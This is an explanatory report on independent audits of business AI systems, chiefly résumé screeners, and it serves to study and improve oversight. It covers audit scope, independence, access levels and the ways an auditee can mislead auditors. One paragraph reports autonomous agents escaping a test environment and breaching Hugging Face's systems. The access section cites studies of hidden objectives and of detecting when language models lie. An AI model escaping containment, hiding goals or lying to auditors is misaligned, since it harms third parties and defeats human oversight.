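# Third-party audits of AI models in business: what they can verify about performance, training data and inequity

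## What a third-party audit of a business AI model is

A third-party audit of an AI model is a systematic check of the model, or of a company's use of it, against stated criteria. The auditor is independent of both the company that built the model and the company that uses it. Businesses use these models to rank job applicants, price loans, pick patients for extra care and choose who sees an advertisement. The people affected rarely see the model, and a company that buys one may know little about it beyond what the vendor disclosed. An audit can give both groups evidence about the model. The company being audited is called the auditee, and an audit criterion is a stated requirement that the evidence either meets or fails to meet.

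### Audits, evaluations, self-assessments and certificates

In management standards, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are met. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces this wording under *Audit*. Nobody responsible for what is being audited may carry out the audit.

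AI researchers use the word "audit" more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 papers on audits that look beyond a model to the system around it. Fewer than half of the papers used the term "auditor", and those that did usually didn't state the auditor's position or qualifications. In 46.6% of the 58 papers, the system's own developers took part in the audit. The review contrasts this with aircraft certification, which requires independent external auditors, a traceable process tied to a standard, and tests at the level where the fault would occur.

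An evaluation is broader than an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. Measuring that a résumé screener judges 80% of applicants correctly is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit if someone without a stake in the result checks the 80% against a stated requirement. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), all affiliated with the audit firm BABL AI, add in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that an audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that readers can act on. A risk assessment, by contrast, can end in an open list of possible harms.

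Self-assessment covers the checks a company makes of itself, including those it buys from contractors without firm safeguards against conflicts of interest. Such checks can have real consequences. In 2018 it became public that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But outsiders have to take the company's word for most of these checks. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call testing by the product team itself "evaluation" or "assurance". Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, reserve "assurance" for work that examines both what a system does and how the company builds and runs it, and that continues throughout the system's life to improve it.

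After an audit, a body may decide to certify that the auditee meets a published standard. An audit can also end with a report and no certificate.

### First, second and third parties

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited. A company's own staff carry out first-party audits, its contractors carry out second-party audits, and researchers, journalists or others who have no contract with it carry out third-party audits. Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a second-party audit is typically one that a customer makes of a supplier, and third-party audits include those done for certification and those required by statute. A paid audit of a hiring tool can therefore be second-party under the paper's definition and third-party under ISO's.

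The disagreement has led to disputes over actual audits. Two academics, Wilson and Mislove, worked as contractors for the candidate-screening company pymetrics to audit its system, examining the code and testing it on deliberately biased data. They published their method and results in full. When pymetrics marketed the study as a "third-party audit", other researchers still objected in an open letter because the company had funded it and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, another screening company, hired the audit firm ORCAA, then drew criticism for misrepresenting the findings and requiring readers to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report.

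Lam and colleagues take a workable middle position, counting an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays for the audit under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as is normal in financial auditing. Business audits mostly need this wider definition, since a company required to obtain an audit has to hire someone. But the auditor's independence then depends on how good the safeguards are.

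More independent auditors tend to have less access. Costanza-Chock told the radio programme Marketplace, in *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, that second-party auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while third-party auditors, who do publish, have the least access to the system. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that some third-party auditors have to work from public data alone. A paid but independent auditor is meant to have inside access and still produce a finding that outsiders have reason to believe.

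### One model, from training data to hiring decision

An invented example shows where an auditor can look. A software vendor, the developer, gathers 200,000 old job applications from its clients as training data. Each application has a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, which here is whether the applicant was hired. The vendor trains a model to score résumés from 0 to 100. An employer, the deploying company, buys the tool and sets a cut-off of 70. Its recruiters interview the applicants who score above 70 and decide whom to hire. The applicants are the affected people, and they usually have no say in the choice of tool.

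The auditor can begin with the training data and ask whose applications are among the 200,000 and what the label records. The label "was hired" records a past recruiter's decision, not how well the person then did the job, so a model that predicts it perfectly will reproduce the recruiters' preferences along with their skill.

An auditor with black-box access to the model can only send inputs and see outputs. This is enough to submit two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and code. Diakopoulos describes another kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers the surrounding material, including the training data. If the vendor has built its screener on another company's general-purpose model, the vendor itself may lack access to some of this. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a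 company building on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) is fully credible only if that model has also been audited.

The employer controls the cut-off and the recruiters, so the same model can have quite different effects. With a cut-off of 50, more people get through, and the gap between groups may widen or narrow. Recruiters may also overrule the score, or follow it without reading the résumé. An audit of the model alone misses these effects, and much testing covers only the model. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

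Finally, the auditor can look at outcomes. The employer knows how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it hampers almost every attempt to measure a screening model's accuracy.

Either the vendor or the employer can be audited. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* distinguishes four parties: the one responsible for the system, the one that measures it, the one that engages the auditor and the one that will use the report. A regulator or a corporate customer may both engage the auditor and use the report.

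Three questions about this screener call for different evidence:

- Does the model do as well as the people whose work it does? That takes a comparison with recruiters reading the same résumés, judged by a standard other than the recruiters' own past choices.
- Do the training data represent the people it is used on? If most of the 200,000 applications came from young graduates in large cities, its scores for a fifty-year-old returning to work in a small town rest on thin evidence.
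- Does its use widen inequities? The answer depends on what would have happened to the same applicants without the model.

A good result on performance, training data or inequity does not settle the other two. A model can outperform recruiters on average and still do worse than them for one group. A perfectly representative record of past hiring will include any discrimination that occurred.

### The basic rates

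Suppose 1,000 people apply and, as a trial, the employer interviews all of them regardless of their score. It then knows which applicants were suitable, at least in its interviewers' judgement, and can compare them with the applicants the model selected.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Suitable at interview | 300 | 160 |
| Selected by the model | 300 | 128 |
| Selected and suitable | 240 | 104 |
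| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 35% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool selects. Here it is 50% for group A (300 of 600) and 32% for group B (128 of 400). If a tool gives scores without a cut-off, an auditor can instead use the scoring rate, which is the share of a group scoring above a set point such as the median. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate, so group B's is 32/50, or 0.64. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, so this screener would fail it.

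The other two rates measure mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the model selects, which was 60 of 300 in group A and 24 of 240 in group B. The false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the model rejects, which was 60 of 300 in group A and 56 of 160 in group B.

Overall accuracy would have hidden the difference, because the model judges exactly 80% of applicants correctly in each group even though it is far more likely to reject a suitable person in group B. With group A's error rates, the model would have selected 176 people in group B, or 44%, giving an impact ratio of 0.88, which passes the four-fifths rule. The model's errors therefore account for 12 of the 18 percentage points between the groups' selection rates, and the different shares of suitable applicants account for the other 6. Attributing even those 6 points to suitability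 assumes that the interviewers judged both groups fairly.

The 18-point gap is a disparity, a measured difference between groups, whatever its cause. An inequity is a disparity that someone judges unfair or avoidable. Many people would accept some of the gap if the job legally requires a licence that fewer people in group B hold, but fewer would accept it if the model marks applicants down for years spent raising children. An auditor can measure the disparity and trace some of its causes, but calling it an inequity also requires a value judgement, and the audit criteria have to specify whose judgement applies.

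The legal status of the four-fifths rule is uncertain. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978 (NT Lakis, *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*). In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact, meaning for neutral-looking policies that fall harder on one group, would remain even without the Guidelines. The ratio can still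 be used as a measurement whatever happens to the 0.80 threshold.

### Where the practice came from, and who asks for it

AI auditing draws on two older practices. Social scientists have long tested for discrimination by sending out pairs of applicants, matched in everything but race or sex, and comparing the replies. In financial auditing, which is backed by US statutes from the Securities Act of 1933 to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an outside professional checks a company's accounts for people who cannot check them themselves. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard applied the first approach to software and found, as Nandi recounts, that Google was 25% more likely to show advertisements suggesting an arrest record for names that sounded Black. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed a commercial score for predicting reoffending and showed that it had a higher false positive rate for Black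 defendants than for white ones. In 2018 "Gender Shades", by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender, using a set of faces sorted by both gender and skin type. The systems misclassified darker-skinned women most often, which results for women as a whole or darker-skinned people as a whole would have obscured. The study needed no cooperation from the companies.

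Some demand for audits comes from law. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to assess candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, but *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) explains that employers don't have to take any specific action based on the results. Other legislatures have stopped short of requiring audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that forbids AI with a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, and a Connecticut law, effective from October 2027, that focuses on disclosure but lets courts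 consider evidence of anti-bias testing. Both give cautious employers a reason to test anyway. Demand also comes from settlements, such as the US Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing advertisements, whose terms included an outside reviewer.

Customers and insurers also ask for audits, and some companies volunteer for them. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit can give developers of frontier models early warning of faults, an advantage in bidding for contracts, and evidence of reasonable care if a case comes to court. Vendors of hiring software have much the same motives, but so far these motives have not been enough to make audits routine. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that independent assurance is still underused, and reports that outsiders who provide it often struggle to get access to the systems and documents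 they need.

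## Agreeing the scope, the auditor's independence and the access

Before testing begins, the auditor and the company that hires it sign a contract that sets out what the auditor will examine, how much of the system it will see and, usually, who may publish the result. These terms largely determine how much readers can conclude from a favourable finding, because an auditor who never sees the training data cannot find faults in it.

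### Writing the scope

"Audit the résumé screener for bias" would be too loose an instruction. A vendor may run several versions of a model at once, each employer sets its own cut-off, and "bias" could mean unequal selection rates or unequal error rates. A tighter scope for the invented screener might look like this:

| Part of the scope | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, as it ran from January to June | Later versions |
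| Use | Ranking applicants for sales jobs at one employer, with a cut-off of 70 | Other employers, jobs and cut-offs |
| Groups | Women and men, five racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two | Age and disability |
| Criterion | An impact ratio of at least 0.80 for every group with 50 or more applicants | Whether high scorers do the job well |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable | |

Vendors retrain their models, so if version 3.3 goes live in July, applicants will face a model that nobody has audited. The scope includes combinations of sex and race because separate results for each can hide a gap like the one "Gender Shades" found for darker-skinned women. Results for very small groups are unstable. In a group of 20 applicants, one extra selection raises the selection rate by five percentage points.

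Lam and colleagues argue that a criterion is usable only if the evidence available to the auditor is enough for an unambiguous opinion on it. The criterion in the table meets this requirement, unlike "The model treats applicants fairly."

The level of assurance, a term from financial auditing, describes how much work supports the auditor's opinion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the auditee meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that it saw nothing to suggest that the auditee fails to meet them. A hurried reader can confuse the two opinions, so the report has to state the level.

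### Checking the auditee's tests, or running new ones

Lam and colleagues call their method the criterion audit. It measures a system against a law or another published standard. The criteria are public, the auditor has standardised training, and readers can see at least some of the results.

Lam and colleagues base their procedure on indirect verification, in which the auditee runs the tests and the auditor checks the evidence instead of testing the system directly. The auditor first learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews. The auditee then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion and asks for whatever is missing. To verify the documents, the auditor may examine official communication logs or watch the auditee's staff repeat a calculation. The published report gives a result for each criterion and an overall opinion, and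 a certificate records whether the system passed. The auditee may read the full report before publication, but only to point out factual errors and important omissions.

For New York City's hiring law, the method produces 14 criteria. Eight cover the calculation of impact ratios, three cover whether someone in the company is accountable for the risk of bias, and three cover the company's own risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the calculation. Lam and colleagues added the rest because the calculation depends on choices that a careless company could make badly. For example, the auditee must justify what it counts as a positive outcome, since interview rates and hiring rates can give different ratios. Findings from one part can also affect the checks in another. If the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact applicants on the first page of results, the person checking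 the impact ratios should ask whether they take page position into account.

Indirect verification is cheaper for a company with hundreds of algorithms and an internal audit team. Lam and colleagues also argue that it protects independence, because auditors who run their own tests must judge the rigour of their own work. This second argument is weaker, because although an auditor may well judge its own test too favourably, a colleague can review that test, and the auditee has a much stronger interest in the result. Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping, and that auditors can combine the two approaches. Their firm, BABL AI, sells criterion audits, and its published reports include one on the hiring platform Eightfold.

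Indirect verification is weakest on the data that goes into the auditee's tests. Suppose the employer in the earlier example submits a spreadsheet of 1,000 applicants and an impact ratio of 0.64. Watching an analyst recompute the ratio confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the spreadsheet contains every applicant. To check that, the auditor has to trace records back to the system that received the applications. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* sets a stricter requirement, that the auditor have unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained models so that it can evaluate the system directly. A sensible compromise is to let the auditee run the routine tests, while the auditor draws its own sample and repeats the calculations on which the opinion depends.

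### What the pymetrics and HireVue audits left out

The disputed audits of pymetrics and HireVue show how much depends on an audit's scope. To build a model for a client, pymetrics had 50 to 100 of the client's best employees play twelve games derived from psychological research, then trained the model to distinguish their play from that of a comparison group. Before release, pymetrics tested each model on a separate set of past players, typically more than 10,000, who had stated their sex and ethnicity. It claimed that every model it deployed had an impact ratio of at least 0.80, whether the client set the pass mark at the 50th or the 70th percentile of scores.

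A team from Northeastern University audited this claim in the summer of 2020. As described by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the scope came down to five questions:

- Does the code compute the impact ratio correctly?
- Do the models use demographic data as an input?
- Could corrupted or biased training data get an unfair model past the tests?
- Do safeguards exist against mistakes or malice by the company's own staff?
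- Could the way pymetrics prepares its data make the tests misleading?

The researchers read the source code and found that it computed the ratios correctly and kept demographic data out of training. They then acted as a dishonest client and tried to produce a biased model that the tests would miss by manipulating the employee data, but failed. They also found that the software would let a data scientist upload a model without running the tests. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the researchers judged a reasonable safeguard.

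By agreement, the team did not question the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness, look at combinations such as Black men or Asian women, or examine whether the games measure anything that matters for a job. Wilson and colleagues' reasons were that the measure and the categories came from US regulators, and that computer scientists were not qualified to judge psychological tests. The team also left out pymetrics' annual retesting of deployed models. This matters for job applicants because the tests before release used past players from pymetrics' own database, with the groups in equal proportions. A model could pass those tests and still produce a ratio below 0.80 among one employer's applicants.

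The audit therefore supports only the conclusion that pymetrics ran the fairness test it said it ran. Brookings rated it much more thorough than HireVue's audit but noted that it disclosed no bias statistics for the finished models. Evidence on whether the games predict performance had to come from elsewhere. The chief executive of pymetrics, Frida Polli, told HR Brew that a validation study was under review for publication (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022).

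ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered one use of one product, the "pre-built assessments", which scored recorded interviews and games on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. In the audited case, employers used the scores to rank people early in their careers. The top group went on to an interview, the bottom group was rejected, and a person reviewed those in between. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) warns that this was "not a comprehensive audit" of HireVue's algorithms. The audit left out custom assessments, which HireVue builds around a client's own measures, such as sales or length of service. To check accuracy, ORCAA asked whether the models predicted the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, and concluded that they did. This check did not cover how the candidates would have performed in the job.

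Most of the work consisted of interviews. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the assessments could fail, then agreed with HireVue on steps to take. This revealed at least one problem, a difference between ethnic groups in how often HireVue set videos aside for human review. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos because they had too little content to score. Very short answers, which minority candidates gave more often, were a main cause. HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals to human reviewers but doesn't show whether the candidates did better or worse as a result. ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about which remedies were in place without checking them.

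In its press release, HireVue quoted the finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Critics objected that the audit was too narrow to support the impression this quotation gave. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, said that turning ORCAA's thoughtful analysis into marketing undermined the whole field. Brookings added that ORCAA had examined documents without independently analysing HireVue's data or models, and had not covered the types of model most likely to show bias. It suggested that under clear professional standards, the work might count as a case study instead of an audit.

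HireVue replied that the press release had stated the scope and that the report was public, although readers had to sign an agreement to see it. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access, that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, and that the two had chosen a representative one. According to ORCAA's report, however, the use case was "not necessarily common or representative", and ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told The Markup she could not comment on the audit. Outsiders therefore can't establish who narrowed the scope, which is a good reason to publish the contract, as the Northeastern team did.

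### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Both companies paid their auditors. Brookings observes that the more thorough audit came from academics who had other income, and the less thorough one from a firm that depended directly on audit fees. Two cases cannot prove that money made the difference, but an audit firm that needs clients has an incentive to please the companies that choose it.

Lam and colleagues warn of opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve its system. Little prevents auditors from winning business by making their audits easy to pass, and a firm that follows stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose work. The risk is greater if the company can withhold an unfavourable report. For example, if a borderline tool has an independent 50% chance of passing with each of three auditors, a company that tries all three has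 an 87.5% chance of at least one pass, and the public may see only that result. Possible remedies include government selection of the auditor, a ban on audit firms selling other services to the same client, and liability for auditors who give false assurance.

The Northeastern contract dealt with some of these problems. The fee was a grant to the university, which pymetrics paid in full before the team delivered its findings, so payment could not depend on the result. Wilson and colleagues considered working for free but decided against it, partly because that would shut out auditors without other income. They could publish unfavourable results, and only source code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential. If they found a fault, they had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix it before discussing it publicly. The company could review drafts, but the auditors had the final say over the text.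 They also kept their test methods secret from pymetrics. These terms protect an auditor from pressure once work has begun, but they do much less to prevent the scope from being too narrow from the start.

Many companies refuse such terms or avoid audits altogether. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the audit company Parity, told The Markup that she had declined audits because the companies insisted on reviewing them before publication. O'Neil said she most often lost jobs because lawyers feared that an audit might find a problem the company couldn't fix, and that the company would then lose "plausible deniability".

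Staff who move between audit firms and their clients create another conflict of interest. Someone who recently built a screening model is badly placed to audit it, and an auditor hoping for a job with the client may be too lenient. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, a minimum gap between the two jobs.

### The rules in California and Europe

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that wrote several of these safeguards into California law (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, one of them, AB 1405, bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (enacted text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply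 with state law. A voluntary test of a screener's accuracy, with no link to a legal duty, therefore seems to fall outside the act.

Registered auditors must follow these rules on independence:

- They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A reasonable fee does not count as such a tie.
- They may not audit systems or controls that they themselves materially designed, built or ran.
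- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while the audit is under way.

An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from joining the auditee for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version drops this ban, so an auditor can start work at the auditee soon after signing the report. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules.

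The auditor's report must set out the scope, the results with supporting documents, and the limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or access. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years. But they owe the report only to the auditee, and the act does not require anyone to publish it. The auditee also chooses its auditor, so it could look for one likely to give a favorable opinion, though only among registered firms, which risk removal from the register for breaking the rules.

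SB 813 creates a further status, the "independent verification organization", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Such an organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. No company has to hire one. In a court case over harm from an AI system, an audit under the identified standards is relevant but not conclusive. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, intended the framework to be voluntary, as his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* explains. The framework takes effect on 1 January 2027.

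International standards set similar rules for certification bodies. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, including requirements on what their auditors must know. The certificate concerns the company's management system, so a company can hold one even if its résumé screener has an impact ratio of 0.64.

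The EU AI Act often does not require an outside auditor. Article 43 lets providers (the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name) assess most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III themselves, including recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, including one on data quality, and then declares that the system conforms. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the recognised European standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated for the task. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body too.

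The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on Annex III systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a company planning an assessment should check the current consolidated text. A declaration that a hiring tool conforms to the Act does not show that anyone outside the provider has examined it.

### Levels of access

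The contract also has to specify what the auditor can see. For the résumé screener, the main possibilities are:

| Access to | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | "Interview" or "reject" | Compare selection rates |
| Scores | The score from 0 to 100 behind each decision | Try other cut-offs, and detect small effects of changing a name |
| Internals | Code, parameters and intermediate calculations | Look for inputs that stand in for race or sex |
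| Training data | The 200,000 old applications and their labels | Check whose applications the model learned from |
| Logs | Real applications, scores and decisions, with dates and versions | Check which model was in use, and how often recruiters overruled it |
| Staff | The developers and recruiters | Learn about practices that nobody wrote down |

An auditor may have one kind of access without another. ORCAA, for example, talked to HireVue's staff but did not look at the code or training data. Companies may limit access to protect trade secrets and private information, and people have used even ordinary interfaces to extract training data (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

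They also describe how tightly a company can restrict an outside investigation. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report.

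Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argued in 2024 that audits need at least black-box access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued the same year that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, which is compatible with the first position. They reasoned that access to a model's inner workings lets auditors search for failures more effectively, and that documents about its development help them decide where to look. The evidence that greater access helps is mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's parameters and training data uncovered an objective that the developers had hidden in it, while a team with only the ordinary interface did not. They also cite a comparison in which deception detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than detectors that did not.

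Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on the question the audit has to answer. They varied three things at once: how deep into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large a "probe" it could use. The probe was a neural network that they trained to do the auditor's job, using models for which they already knew the right answer.

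In the first experiment, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With larger probes, going from few queries to many cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while deeper access to the model cut it by only 1 to 3. The fairness gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

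Sampling error leads to the same conclusion for the résumé screener, which selected 50% of group A and 32% of group B. If an auditor estimates the 18-point gap from 50 random applicants in each group, the standard error is about 9.7 percentage points, so a second sample could easily show a gap of 8 points or 28. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points. Reading the model's parameters would do little to improve this estimate, though it might help explain why the gap exists, a question the experiment did not test.

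In the second experiment, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had submitted, chosen so that the yes/no prediction was reversed but looked plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.50. From yes/no predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. To detect that a "yes" belonged to a different applicant, it would have had to learn the model itself. Access to the numerical score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the model's last hidden layer, one of the intermediate stages of a neural network's calculation, raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first hidden layer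 raised it by a further 0.05. Even with all three, detection was still far from certain on average.

Both experiments used synthetic data and small classifiers with five input features. Real auditors don't have a thousand similar models with known answers to train a probe on. The exact figures therefore won't apply to a commercial screening tool, but the explanation for the first result should.

A third experiment used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and tested whether the probe could recognise when a model was lying. Some internal access helped a lot. A probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer reached an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. But an auditor with deep access can still be wrong about behaviour it has not seen before. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from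 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds.

### When the auditee shows the wrong model or a chosen sample

Besides swapping answers, an auditee could mislead an auditor by handing over a fairer model than the one it runs or by leaving inconvenient records out of the data. This can also happen by accident. An engineer may export the newest version of the model instead of the one in use, or a database query may drop incomplete applications that come mostly from one group.

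Missing records can change an audit's result. The screener selected 300 of 600 applicants in group A and 128 of 400 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.64. If the employer's file leaves out 80 rejected applicants from group B, the group's selection rate becomes 128 out of 320, or 40%, and the ratio rises to 0.80, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Every record in the file is genuine, and an auditor who recomputes the ratio from it will also get 0.80.

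To detect applicants missing from the employer's file, the auditor needs a list of applicants from another source, such as the confirmation emails that the application system sent. If 80 of 1,000 applicants are missing from the file and the auditor looks up 50 names drawn at random from the list, the chance of finding all 50 in the file is under 2%. The check works only if the employer hasn't also altered the list.

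When a vendor has built many models, the auditor should choose which ones to examine. Brookings recommends random samples, possibly drawn separately for each type of model or job, and advises auditors not to assume good faith. The Northeastern team did assume good faith. It received a blank template and seven completed model-building files, five of which pymetrics itself had drawn at random from recent client work. The researchers also watched a pymetrics data scientist train, test and deploy a model, and confirmed that the process matched the code they had read. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge the assumption of good faith as a limitation. A live demonstration offers decent protection against honest mistakes, but a company that wanted to deceive auditors could stage one.

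To check more reliably which model is in use, the auditor can run past applications from the log through the model it was given and compare the new scores with the recorded ones. If an applicant who scored 64 in March now scores 73, either the model or the way it processes applications has changed. The company must have kept the deployed version and its data for this to work, and Brookings says audited companies should be required to keep them. The auditor can also compare the model file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file changes, with that of the file on the live server, but someone the auditor trusts has to observe that server. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove some facts about a model or its training data without revealing either, which may reduce the need for trust.

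An auditor can also submit invented applications through the ordinary application page, where the vendor can't easily tell them from real ones, and compare the results with those from the model supplied for the audit. Doing this without permission can be legally risky. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an auditor and researcher, told The Markup that auditors without access to a system's code have risked breaking computer-access laws. The risk is smaller if the employer is the client and the vendor's model is under suspicion, because the employer can agree to receive the test applications without telling the vendor which ones they are.

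## Comparing the model with the people whose work it does

Once an auditor has the right model and a complete set of records, it can test whether the model does the job as well as the people who did it before. National Law Review's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence Systems for Bias in Employment Decision-Making* (2025) calls this effectiveness auditing, which covers whether a tool performs as advertised, beats the employer's current process, and behaves consistently across roles, sites and time. Vendors tend to offer a single accuracy figure instead, but "90% accurate" means little unless readers know how often recruiters would have been right about the same applicants.

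### What makes the comparison fair

The model and the recruiters should judge the same applicants. If the recruiters' results come from last year and the model's from this year, a change in who applied could explain the whole difference. The auditor can avoid this by giving both the same sample of past applications that the vendor did not use for training.

The model and the people it is compared with should also have the same information. A recruiter who has phoned an applicant has more information than a model given only the résumé. An employer may still want to compare the two processes, phone call included, but that comparison doesn't show whether the recruiter or the model makes better decisions from the same information.

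The auditor needs a measure of success other than the recruiters' own opinion. If the auditor scores the model by how often it agrees with the recruiters, the recruiters get 100% by definition and the model can at best match them. ORCAA's accuracy check on HireVue had a similar limit. Sales figures or length of service are better measures. A manager's performance rating is less clear-cut because it is also a human opinion and may be biased too.

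The people in the comparison should resemble those whose work the model takes over and work under similar conditions. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. Experts given ten minutes per résumé would set the standard too high, and volunteers with no hiring experience would probably set it too low.

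Published comparisons often break these rules or omit the details readers need to check them. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, which measure how well people do on a test given to a model. It concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support claims that models outperform people. *HumanVQA* (2026) found similar gaps in 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested.

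Better reporting would help with these comparisons. *BetterBench* (2024) gives full marks on this point only to benchmarks that explain how they measured human performance, including whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, also asks for a description of any differences between the test given to the model and the test given to people.

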